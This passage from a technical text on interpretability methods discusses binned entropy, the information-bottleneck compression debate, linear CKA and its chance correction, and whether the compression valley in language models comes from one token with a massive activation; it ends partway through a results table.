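With bin edges at every even number, all four tokens keep separate codes and the entropy stays at ln 4. With edges only at −2 and 2, the square's tokens all share one code, and the stretch separates them into two pairs, which raises the entropy. Bins that adapt to the layer's range lower the entropy instead, because they are three times as wide after the stretch and no longer separate 1 from −1 in the second feature.

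Adaptive bins are especially risky for language models. If one value in a layer is 1,000 and the others are below 1, thirty bins across the full range put all the ordinary values into one bin, and the layer seems to have compressed them. With fixed bins, hidden states that grow with depth spread over more bins, so entropy rises even when their arrangement stays the same.

Wide models also have too many possible codes. With only two bins for each of GPT-2 small's 768 columns, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible codes. A sample of 1,000 hidden states will probably contain 1,000 different codes, which gives an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, at every layer. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) suggests checking its estimates by dividing the number of different codes by the number of samples. As this ratio approaches 1, the estimate stops reflecting what the network has learned,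 and the standard corrections for small samples don't fix the problem.

The same study avoids choosing bins by using the pattern of on and off ReLU neurons as the code. A ReLU neuron is off, meaning it outputs zero, when its input is negative. Each layer's code includes the patterns of all earlier layers, so its entropy cannot fall with depth, which limits its use for finding compression across layers. The method also requires a network that is linear within each region of its input, which a standard transformer is not because of attention.

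### How bins produced compression

In the late 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether networks compress their inputs during training. The dispute was largely about binning, and the same measurement problem affects entropy curves over depth. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. Its neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1, and they divided this range into 30 equal bins. They then plotted each layer's estimated information about the input against its estimated information about the class, on a graph called the information plane. Information about the input rose early in training and then fell for a long time. They called this fall compression and proposed that it explains why networks perform well on new data.

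In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with the original code. The compression disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the smallest and largest values that occurred in training.

They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. Since the input determines the bin, the estimated information about the input equals the entropy of the bins. With a weight of 0.01, almost every output lands in one of the two bins next to zero, so the entropy is 1 bit. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread across the whole range and the entropy is about 4.9 bits, nearly the maximum for 30 bins. With a very large weight, almost every output lies near −1 or 1, and the entropy falls back towards 1 bit. But tanh is reversible, so in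 exact arithmetic the output determines the input at any of these weights.

Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate for a tanh network can rise and fall in the same way. With ReLU, the positive outputs spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising. That rise depends on the bins as much as the fall does, so the ReLU curves don't show that the network gained information about its input.

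Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement on the original type of network with bins of different sizes in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). As the bins shrank, the curves flattened and converged on ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, the full entropy of the input. Theory predicts this because a network with reversible activation functions and no internal noise gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own hidden state for almost all choices of weights, so the true information never changes. If the inputs are continuous, the true information is infinite.

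The falls that earlier researchers measured still reflected a real change in the hidden states. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with a little random noise added to every neuron, which makes the information finite and allows it to change. In some of these networks, the information fell during training as the hidden states of inputs from the same class formed tighter clusters. They found similar clustering in networks without added noise and showed that binned entropy tracks it. Entropy computed with coarse bins therefore measures whether hidden states are closer together than the width of a bin.

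Adding noise still requires choosing how much to add. Goldfeld and colleagues' classifier for images of handwritten digits made about 50 errors both without noise and with a noise level of 0.05, but 86 errors at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. Less noise keeps the network closer to the original but requires more samples. For one experiment, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the plot's range, but they used four million after checking that the estimate was stable. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) add noise only when calculating the information, and they concede that their choice of noise level is "somewhat arbitrary".

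The claimed link between compression and performance on new data was not well supported either. Saxe and colleagues found that networks could generalise without compressing, and vice versa. The evidence in the studies Geiger reviews is mixed. One group found compression in some ReLU networks, depending on their random starting weights, but not on average.

The true curve is also flat for language models, so any dip in a binned curve comes from the binning. Plotting the curve at several bin widths shows whether a dip persists, and so whether the clustering occurs at more than one scale.

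Trying to rebuild the input is a more direct test for lost information. *Opening the Black Box: predicting the trainability of deep neural networks with reconstruction entropy* (Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger, 2024) uses the word "HELLO" to show that relative entropy can be above zero even when no information is lost. The letters are 8, 5, 12, 12, 15 as positions in the alphabet and 72, 69, 76, 76, 79 in the computer code ASCII. The relative entropy between the two sets of numbers, after scaling each to sum to one, is 0.046, although they spell the same word. The researchers instead train small networks to reconstruct an image from each layer, and compare the reconstruction with the original. A good reconstruction proves that the layer still contains the information, but a poor one may only mean that the small network couldn't extract it.

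### The binary autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* also uses reconstruction, but to learn a code instead of relying on fixed bins. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. This one multiplies a hidden state by a learned matrix, which by default produces four times as many numbers as the hidden state has. It sets negative numbers to 0 and all others to 1, then uses a second matrix to rebuild the hidden state from these bits. Training penalises poor reconstruction, high entropy in the code and correlation between bits. The researchers estimate the entropy of a set of hidden states by finding how often each bit is on and adding up the contributions of all the bits.

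The method was tested on artificial vectors made by adding random subsets of r fixed directions, so that the true entropy was r bits. The estimates were accurate with the penalties and clearly too high without them. This supports the method, but it also shows that the estimate depends on how the autoencoder was trained, much as a binned estimate depends on bin width.

Summing the entropies of individual bits avoids a limit set by the sample size. The Llama 3.2-1B experiment used 262,144 (2¹⁸) texts, so an estimate from counts of whole codes could not exceed 18 bits. The sum can be higher, but it equals the entropy of the whole code only if the bits are independent, and training merely discourages correlation between pairs of bits. The published formula also omits the entropy term for when a bit is off. Under that formula, a bit that is on 10% of the time contributes 0.33 bits and one that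 is on 90% of the time contributes 0.14, although both have an entropy of 0.47. If the software implements the formula as published, swapping 0 and 1 would change the estimate.

The autoencoder's entropy estimate rises with depth in Llama 3.2-1B, which is compatible with the dip in prompt entropy typical of left-to-right language models (the compression valley). The estimate measures variation at one token position across many texts, while prompt entropy measures variation among the tokens within one text. Hidden states at one position can become more varied across texts even as those within each text become more similar.

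Some of the rise might come from the method. Each layer and token position has its own autoencoder, and the reconstruction penalty depends on the absolute size of the error. If hidden states have larger norms in deeper layers and are not rescaled first, the same percentage error produces a larger penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to use more bits. Comparing layers at the same percentage error would test this.

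The study also reports an exception to the rise in entropy with prompt length. Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the entropy at the last token when the model classified the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers conclude that learning from examples in a prompt works by removing information. But all these prompts end just before the model gives its answer, so the examples may simply make the last-token states more alike, while the earlier tokens still hold the details of the review.

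Applying the matrix-based formula to the same last-token vectors would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of entropy. The covariance matrix would have only one row per hidden dimension, so even 262,144 texts would be manageable. If the resulting entropy also rose with depth, the difference from prompt entropy would come mainly from comparing texts instead of tokens. If it dipped, the difference would more likely come from the method of turning hidden states into bits.

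## Computing linear CKA between adjacent layers

Shuffling the tokens of one layer leaves its prompt entropy unchanged but alters its linear CKA with the next layer, because CKA requires the tokens to be in the same order in both layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed linear CKA for comparing neural networks, though statisticians had used the same quantity since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient.

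### Two forms of one formula

Let X and Y be the tables of hidden states at two neighbouring layers, with the same n tokens in the same order. The calculation has four steps:

1. In both tables, subtract each column's mean from that column.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by ‖K‖ × ‖L‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

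Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It is 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

The same number comes from dot products between columns instead of rows:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The two forms agree because the total in step 3 is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so the total equals the trace of YᵀXXᵀY, which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX.

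The square and the rectangle from the entropy example can serve as two adjacent layers. Their columns already average to zero. The square's Gram matrix appeared earlier, and the rectangle's is:

```
 10    8   -8  -10
  8   10  -10   -8
 -8  -10   10    8
-10   -8    8   10
```

The entry-by-entry products add up to 160. The squared entries add up to 32 for the square and 1,312 for the rectangle, so CKA is 160/√(32 × 1,312), or 0.781. In the column form, YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries also add up to 12² + 4² = 160.

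As with prompt entropy, the column form needs less computation and memory when there are more tokens than columns, and the Gram form needs less when there are fewer. For a 128-token prompt in a model of width 4,096, a Gram matrix has about 16,000 entries and XᵀX has 17 million. For 100,000 pooled tokens, a Gram matrix would take 40 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while XᵀX still takes 67 megabytes. The column form also lets a program process tokens in batches, keeping running totals of the three products and of the column sums needed for centring, and discarding the hidden states as it goes. Averaging the CKA scores of separate batches is a different calculation, and it has a larger bias because each batch is small.

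### What leaves the score unchanged

Simple changes to the square show how CKA and raw prompt entropy differ. The CKA column compares the original square with the changed one.

| Change to the square | Entropy afterwards | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all tokens by the same angle | 0.693 | 1 |
| Double every number | 0.693 | 1 |
| Add 10 to every token's first feature | 0.055 | 1 |
| Swap the first two tokens' vectors | 0.693 | 0.5 |
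| Multiply the first feature by three | 0.325 | 0.781 |
| Set the second feature to zero | 0 | 0.707 |

Like prompt entropy, CKA is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling. It is also unchanged by adding the same vector to every token, because it centres the representations first. A layer that adds such a vector can therefore sharply reduce raw entropy while the CKA between its input and output remains 1.

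The last two rows show that the size of a drop in CKA is not a reliable measure of how much information is lost. Tripling a feature is reversible, while deleting one merges the four tokens into two pairs and permanently loses information. Yet the two scores differ by only 0.07, and multiplying the feature by ten instead of three would give 0.714, even closer to the score for deletion.

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula in a form that shows CKA measures how well the directions of the two layers line up, weighted by their eigenvalues, so a few large directions can dominate the score. When the directions coincide, as they do for the square and the rectangle, CKA is the cosine between the two lists of eigenvalues, here (4, 4) and (36, 4). If one layer had the first feature stretched by three and the next had the second feature stretched instead, both would have an entropy of 0.325,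 but the lists would be (36, 4) and (4, 36) and CKA would be 0.22.

Tripling one feature is an invertible linear map. Some researchers would prefer a score that such maps don't change, since the next layer's weights could undo them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, has this property. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many columns as rows and whose rows are linearly independent. Some invertible map turns any such layer's table into that of any other, so the score must be the same for every pair. For a 128-token prompt in a model of width 4,096, the curve would be flat however much the layers differed.

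They also tested whether the scores could match layers between networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA found the layer at the same position 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA and its variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. In transformers, most of this difference disappeared, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. These results support using CKA to find corresponding layers in different networks, but they give little evidence about what a small drop between neighbouring layers of one network means.

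### The score of two unrelated layers

Two layers with nothing in common can have a high CKA, such as 0.89, if there are too few tokens. If X and Y are n × p matrices of independent standard normal numbers, each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products, and its square averages n. The numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all p² entries, so it averages np².

In XᵀX, each of the p diagonal entries is a sum of n squares, and the square of that sum averages n² + 2n. The other p(p − 1) entries have squares that average n. Together they come to np(n + p + 1), and the same holds for Y. Dividing one average by the other gives a chance score of about:

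p / (n + p + 1)

With 4,096 features, the uncorrected score is 0.89 on 512 rows and 0.97 on a single 128-token prompt. It would be 0.99 on 32 rows, the number left by the block averaging of Goel and colleagues. Getting it below 0.05 would take about 78,000 rows. Centring effectively uses up one row, which makes no practical difference.

This similarity arises because both layers' Gram matrices have large diagonals. With 4,096 random features, a token's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another token typically has a magnitude of about 64. The diagonal therefore accounts for 89% of the sum of squared entries in a 512-by-512 matrix, even though it contains only 0.2% of the entries.

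Hidden states usually vary along far fewer directions than they have columns, which lowers the chance score. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, p in the formula becomes the effective number of directions, which is the exponential of the order-2 entropy of the centred covariance. A layer of width 4,096 that effectively uses 50 directions would have a chance score of 0.09 on 512 rows, not 0.89. The chance score can therefore change with depth. It tends to drop where entropy dips, which may explain part of a fall in uncorrected CKA.

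### Correcting for chance

The usual correction, the debiased estimator, starts from the uncentred Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero. It then centres each matrix by subtracting from every off-diagonal entry its row's sum and its column's sum, both divided by n − 2, and adding the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The diagonal stays at zero, and steps 3 and 4 are as before. The method needs at least four rows, and the score can be slightly negative for unrelated layers.

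In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested both estimators on random numbers by comparing a 1,024-by-1,024 table with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose as the second table got wider, while the debiased score stayed near zero. For tables of unequal width, they give a formula equivalent to the square root of the product of the two tables' chance scores. It puts the ordinary score at about 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest.

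Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. They also shuffled the data so that matching rows of brain and network activity no longer came from the same image. In the brain scans, which covered 720 images, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the images in the right order than after shuffling. Debiased CKA was small but positive in the right order and about zero after shuffling. Only the debiased version recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers.

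Debiasing reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019), X has 100 rows and 10 columns of random numbers, and Y is X plus independent noise of equal variance. CKA would be 0.5 with unlimited rows, but the ordinary estimate is 0.558 and the debiased estimate is 0.513. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The correction makes the numerator and the quantities under the square root correct on average, but their ratio is still biased.

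Xiong and colleagues find an unbiased estimator for the square of a related distance that leaves out CKA's division. The estimator's error shrinks as rows and columns are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complicated the inputs are. But without the division, the distance depends on scale. If hidden states simply double in length from one layer to the next, the distance grows while CKA stays at 1, so it can't replace CKA where vector lengths change with depth.

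A second source of bias is recording only some of the neurons, which is common in neuroscience, where an electrode picks up a few out of many. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased score stays biased in this case, because its denominator compares each sampled neuron with itself. The same problem arises for a language model if someone keeps a random 500 columns of the hidden states to save memory, but not if they record every column.

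The correction assumes independent rows, an assumption that tokens may not satisfy. If a prompt repeats a word or a template marker, the copies can have nearly the same hidden state. Their dot product then behaves much like a diagonal entry, but the correction does not remove it. Sampling one or a few tokens from each of many texts reduces the problem.

Shuffling is a more general check because it requires no assumption about the distribution of the features. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one table many times, recompute the score each time and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero. They then rescale the real score so that its maximum remains 1. The new zero is useful for adjacent layers, but the method's significance test is of little use there, because a layer that adds to its input will almost always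 score higher than a shuffled copy.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the claim that larger models converge on the same representation, and the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the procedure could have caused the change. The original comparison took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and calibrating that maximum tends to set a single threshold near the highest chance score of any pair. This alone can reverse a trend with size. An adjacent-layer curve avoids the problem if each pair of layers has its own shuffled baseline.

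### The score of an unrelated update

Adjacent layers easily score above chance because Y is X plus an update. A more useful baseline is the score a layer would get if its update were unrelated to the hidden states it was added to.

Suppose the update is independent of the stream and its covariance is r times the stream's, so that it varies in the same directions and the same proportions. The covariance between X and Y is then the same as that of X alone, since the update contributes nothing to it. The covariance of Y is 1 + r times that of X. With many rows, the formula gives:

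CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + r)

Covariance grows with the square of the norm, so an update with a tenth of the stream's norm has r = 0.01 and gives a CKA of 0.99, whether it resolves a pronoun, retrieves a fact or adds noise. An update with half the stream's norm gives 0.80, and one with the same norm, as in Google's demonstration, gives 0.5.

With fewer rows, the chance score c raises the ordinary estimate, whose expected value is about (1 + rc)/(1 + r). An update with the same norm as the stream would then score 0.94 on 512 rows of 4,096 evenly spread features, although the true value is 0.5. Subtracting c and dividing by 1 − c recovers 0.5, which is a good reason to rescale from a shuffled baseline. On one 128-token prompt, the update with a tenth of the stream's norm would score 0.9997, which would make it hard for any layer to stand out.

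CKA depends on the shape of the update as well as its length. If the stream is spread evenly over 4,096 directions and an unrelated update has a tenth of its norm, CKA is 0.99 when the update is also spread evenly, but 0.84 when it lies along a single direction. If instead the stream lies along one direction and the unrelated update is spread over all 4,096, CKA stays above 0.999 even when the update is as long as the stream. An update equal to a tenth of the stream for each token leaves CKA at exactly 1.

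A good way to handle this is to compute the baseline directly from the model's own hidden states:

1. Subtract X from Y to get each token's real update.
2. Replace it with a vector of the same length in a random direction, add this to X and compute CKA between X and the result.
3. Repeat with perhaps 20 random draws and plot the average next to the real score.
4. As a second baseline, shuffle the real updates among the tokens. This keeps their covariance but breaks the link between each update and its token.

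If the real score matches both baselines, that point on the curve reflects only how large and how concentrated the update is, not what the layer computes. A score below both means the update rearranges the tokens more than an unrelated one would, for example by cancelling part of what the stream already contains. A score above both suggests the update mostly strengthens existing differences in the stream. Extreme tokens need separate treatment because shuffling would move their huge updates onto ordinary tokens.

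There is some evidence that the addition accounts for much of the similarity between adjacent layers in real networks. In a 62-layer residual image network, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in the similarity scores because activations resembled one another when taken after the addition but not when taken inside the blocks. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) found that in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the residual stream vector was generally much longer than the update each layer added to it.

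### Different programs, different scores

Two programs for computing CKA can give different results on the same data. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 versions of CKA in five public code repositories. The versions differ in the kernel (the plain dot product or a Gaussian function of distance), in how they estimate the quantity in step 3, and in whether they return a similarity or an angle. The researchers ran them on artificial tables of 40 rows and 20 columns, adding increasing amounts of noise to one copy. The versions gave different curves, and no simple rescaling turned one into another.

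Three of the estimators that Cloos and colleagues describe give these results for the square and the rectangle:

| Treatment of the diagonal | CKA |
|---|---|
| Keep it (ordinary estimator) | 0.781 |
| Centre first, then drop it | 0.662 |
| Set it to zero, then centre with the adjusted formula (debiased estimator) | 0.585 |

The ordinary score describes these four tokens exactly. The other two are meant to estimate what a larger sample would show, and four tokens are far too few for that. The gap between the scores narrows as rows are added, but it can be large for a short prompt in a wide model.

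The reported value also depends on the kernel and the output format. On the random data in Google's demonstration, a Gaussian kernel gives 0.655 and the dot product gives 0.558. Some programs return the arccosine of CKA, which turns 0.781 into an angle of 0.67 radians. Identical layers then score 0 instead of 1, and higher values mean less similar layers.

Forgetting to centre is easier to miss because the result still looks like a sensible score. If 10 is added to the first feature of every token in both the square and the rectangle, CKA stays at 0.781 with centring but is 0.964 without it. Hidden states often share a large common vector, so a program without centring could give near-perfect scores throughout the network. Adding a constant to one column is a quick test, since the score should stay the same. Running the program on two unrelated random tables also shows whether it corrects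 for chance.

### When cosine similarity is enough

A simpler alternative is to compute the cosine between each token's hidden states at two layers and average over tokens. This requires both layers to have the same width, as they do in the residual stream. Unlike CKA, it changes if a layer rotates all the hidden states together. Rotating the square by 90 degrees gives a cosine of 0 for every token and a CKA of 1.

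Jiang and colleagues compared each layer of DeiT-S with its last layer and found that linear CKA and cosine similarity followed the same trend on both a small and a large image dataset. They attribute this to residual connections. A layer that adds a modest update to its input can't easily rotate the whole representation. To test the explanation, they trained nine-layer attention-free networks to recognise handwritten digits, with and without residual connections. CKA tracked both cosine similarity and the final classifier's accuracy on each layer in the networks with residual connections, but tracked neither in the networks without them.

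The formula for an unrelated update suggests why the cosine and CKA agree closely. If the update is at right angles to the stream and its squared length is r times the stream's, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r) and CKA is about the square of that. When the update's norm is a tenth of the stream's, r is 0.01, so the cosine is 0.995 and CKA is about 0.990. CKA adds almost nothing here, and the cosine has the advantage of staying near zero for unrelated vectors however few tokens there are.

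CKA and cosine similarity can disagree between distant layers, even with residual connections. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) computed both measures in *When Does Depth Help?* for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. In two of these models, TabICL and TabICLv2, CKA stayed high over much of the depth while cosine similarity fell as the layers got farther apart. They conclude that individual vectors can turn substantially while their arrangement stays similar. Many small turns from layer to layer could add up to a large one. But their cosine formula, unlike the one Jiang and colleagues used, does not subtract the mean, so part of the fall may come from a change in the vector that all the rows share.

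For adjacent layers of a residual stream, centred cosine similarity is a reasonable first measure, and computing it alongside CKA takes little extra effort. If the cosine drops but debiased CKA does not, the layer has probably rotated the hidden states without changing their positions relative to one another. CKA is better for layers of different widths, for networks without residual connections, and for the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward components, where no running sum keeps the directions aligned.

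## Deciding whether a fall in entropy is compression

In many left-to-right language models, prompt entropy drops in the early layers, stays low through the middle and rises again near the output. Researchers call this shape the compression valley. The shape alone does not show that the model is compressing the text, because one token with a very long vector would produce the same curve.

### Which models have a valley

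Skean and colleagues compared Pythia-410M, BERT-base and Mamba-370M on Wikipedia articles. Mamba is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a summary it updates at every token. Prompt entropy dipped strongly in Pythia's middle layers and stayed high throughout BERT, while Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips. The dip also deepened as Pythia-410M trained, although the model's earliest layers changed little after an initial phase.

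Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each piece of its input from the pieces before it. They argue that this pushes the model to discard distant detail in its middle layers, and that the pressure is weaker in BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once. To test whether the valley is specific to text, they also examined five image models. AIM, which predicts each patch of an image from the previous patches, had a valley. They report no valley in ViT, which learns from labelled images; in BEiT and MAE, which fill in hidden patches; or in DINOv2, which learns to match altered copies of an image.

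Autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba also learns by predicting the next token. The contrast with BERT could also come from where the models apply normalisation. BERT normalises each token's vector after every addition to the residual stream, so no vector can stay much longer than the others. Pythia normalises only the copy that goes into attention or the feed-forward network, so a very long vector can persist in the stream. Among the five image models, only AIM is autoregressive, and it differs from the others in more than its training objective.

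Two modified versions of Llama-3-8B use bidirectional attention, like BERT. The version trained without labels had higher prompt entropy than the original Llama, but the version with an extra stage of supervised training had lower prompt entropy. If the direction of attention determined prompt entropy, it should have risen in both versions or fallen in both.

The effect of training also depends on which entropy is plotted. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), took the last token's hidden state from each of 15,000 web texts and computed the effective rank across texts. In Pythia and OLMo models, the effective rank collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The middle layers went through the same three phases as the last one. So the steady decline that Skean and colleagues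 found applies to tokens within a text, and the hidden states of different texts can be moving apart during that decline.

### One very long token

The rival explanation starts from massive activations, which are extremely large hidden states on one or a few tokens, usually including the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they appear and disappear. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward network of the second layer writes huge values into a few columns of the affected token's vector. Later layers typically add values that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the residual stream carries the huge ones almost unchanged. The feed-forward network of layer 31 then adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the values appear in the fourth and fifth of 28 layers and disappear in the last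 two.

The feed-forward network can do this because it multiplies two transformed copies of its input. For the affected columns, its output is roughly λ × d × cos²θ, where λ is a large constant set by the weights, d is the model's width and θ is the angle between the token's normalised vector and one particular direction. A token whose cosine with that direction is 0.9 gets 324 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.05. The affected columns share almost the same direction, so they spike together.

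Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that when the first token's vector is this long, prompt entropy must be low. Let M be the squared length of that vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction, so α is 0 if the other vectors are perpendicular to it and 1 if they are parallel. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is then at least M + αR.

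The proof is short. Projecting every token onto the first token's direction gives a total squared length of M + αR, and the largest eigenvalue is the highest total that any direction can have. All the eigenvalues add up to M + R. If c = M/R, the largest direction's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

For hidden states that span r directions, this limits the entropy to

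S ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

The first two terms are the entropy of the split between the first token's direction and everything else. The last term is the most that the other directions can add, which happens when they share the remainder equally. One step of the published proof can fail when p is below about 0.37. The bound still holds, because measuring the shares along the first token's direction and any set of directions perpendicular to it gives an entropy at least as high as the true one.

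Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. The first has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, so M is 1,000,000, R is 99 and α is 0. The first token's direction has 99.99% of the total squared length, and the prompt entropy is 0.0015 nats, which equals the bound. Without the first token, the entropy is ln 99, or 4.6 nats, the highest possible for 99 tokens. A plot of the full prompt's entropy would therefore suggest near-total compression, even though the other 99 tokens are as spread out as possible.

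The first token doesn't have to be 1,000 times longer than the others to have this effect. The entropy of the same prompt would be 2.98 nats if the first token had length 10, and 0.10 nats if it had length 100.

### What the correlation and the ablation show

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues recorded entropy and the length of the first token's vector at every layer of six language models. Entropy dropped at the same layer where this vector grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length. In Pythia-410M this happened at layer 5 whatever the input. The two changes also appeared together during training, about 1,000 steps in.

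To measure the link, they standardised each model's two curves and correlated the changes from one layer to the next. The correlation averaged −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama-3-8B was an extreme outlier because its first token is very long at almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

The theorem predicts a strong negative correlation however the other tokens are arranged, so we can infer little about them from the −0.9. We can also infer little about them from the bound's close fit in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues present as evidence that massive activations drive compression. If the other 99 tokens in the example were spaced evenly around a circle, and so lay in only two dimensions, the prompt entropy would be 0.0011 nats instead of 0.0015, and the two cases would look identical on a plot.

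Only the relative length of the tokens' vectors matters. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the valley begins when the other tokens' vectors shrink.

The best causal evidence is an ablation of Llama-3-8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token and left the other tokens' updates alone. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of reaching a hundred times their length or more, and entropy stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the first token's long vector in stages, and the valley in entropy disappeared completely only when the researchers ablated all of these stages.

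The paper is inconsistent about the units of these two numbers. The text gives them in bits, but the caption of the main plot calls the quantity normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum). An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only 1.4 equally used directions, so the ablated model would still be almost completely compressed. For a 128-token prompt, a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 11 directions, and 0.02 to about 1.1. The normalised reading is more plausible, since 0.5 bits would require nearly all the tokens to point the same way without any long vector to explain it.

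The ablation shows that the long token causes the low entropy. But shortening one row of the table raises the entropy even if the other rows don't change. Testing whether the long token makes the model compress the text would require computing the entropy of the other tokens alone, with and without the ablation. If their entropy is lower in the intact model, the long token makes the model compress them.

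### The case for compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe the long token is part of how the model organises its computation, and they propose three phases. In the first phase, which lasts for up to a fifth of the layers, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. The massive activation then appears, and many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) direct most of their attention to the first token, making it an attention sink. The first token contributes almost nothing to these heads, so they have little effect and tokens mostly stop mixing. In roughly the last 15% of layers, vector lengths even out, entropy recovers and attention shifts to specific positions, such as the previous token.

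Measurements of attention support this account. The average entropy of attention, scaled to a maximum of 1, fell from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. In the affected layers of Llama-3-8B, at least 85% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, but none did after the ablation. The long token therefore seems to change how the model processes text. Many classification and search tasks also work best with hidden states from the middle layers.

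Reduced mixing is different from compression, though. A head that does nothing leaves the other tokens' vectors as they were, so it can preserve the differences between tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that sinks prevent too much mixing, which would make the tokens alike.

### The case that it is one token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as keeping high-level context in a few dominant directions while discarding redundancy. But the most dominant direction is that of the first token's vector. If this is the beginning-of-sequence token, its vector is the same for every prompt, so all the information about the text must be in the other tokens, which account for about 0.01% of the total in the 100-token example.

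Even when the first token is an ordinary word, its vector ends up almost the same for every prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave inputs from several tasks to Qwen3-4B, which adds no special token at the start. Once the massive activation had formed at layer 7, the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction for all the inputs, and it stayed that way through the middle layers.

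The low entropy of the residual stream also doesn't restrict what the next layer can use, because no component takes the raw stream as input. The model first normalises each token's vector to a similar length, both before attention and before the feed-forward network. In the 100-token example, this step raises the entropy from 0.0015 to 4.61 nats, the maximum, and preserves each token's own direction.

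Language models apparently don't need a long token, or the compression it produces, to predict text well. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging the normalisation steps suppresses massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Attention sinks remained, so sinks can exist without them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report cases in which an ablation restored entropy but left the sinks.

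For models with a massive activation, the evidence suggests that the valley in raw prompt entropy mainly reflects the first token. The other tokens may still become more concentrated in the middle layers, but the raw curve is not a good way to measure this.

### Recomputing the entropy

A few lines of code can remove the effect of a token with an unusually long vector. The simplest test is to delete the first token's row at every layer and replot the entropy curve. Another is to scale every token's vector to length one, which also handles long vectors elsewhere in the prompt. A more thorough test deletes the extreme rows, subtracts the mean of the remaining rows from each, and then scales them to length one.

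These are the results for three artificial prompts of 100 tokens, in nats:

| Hidden states | Raw | First token deleted | All scaled to length one | Deleted, centred and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of length 1,000, the rest perpendicular | 0.0015 | 4.60 | 4.61 | 4.58 |
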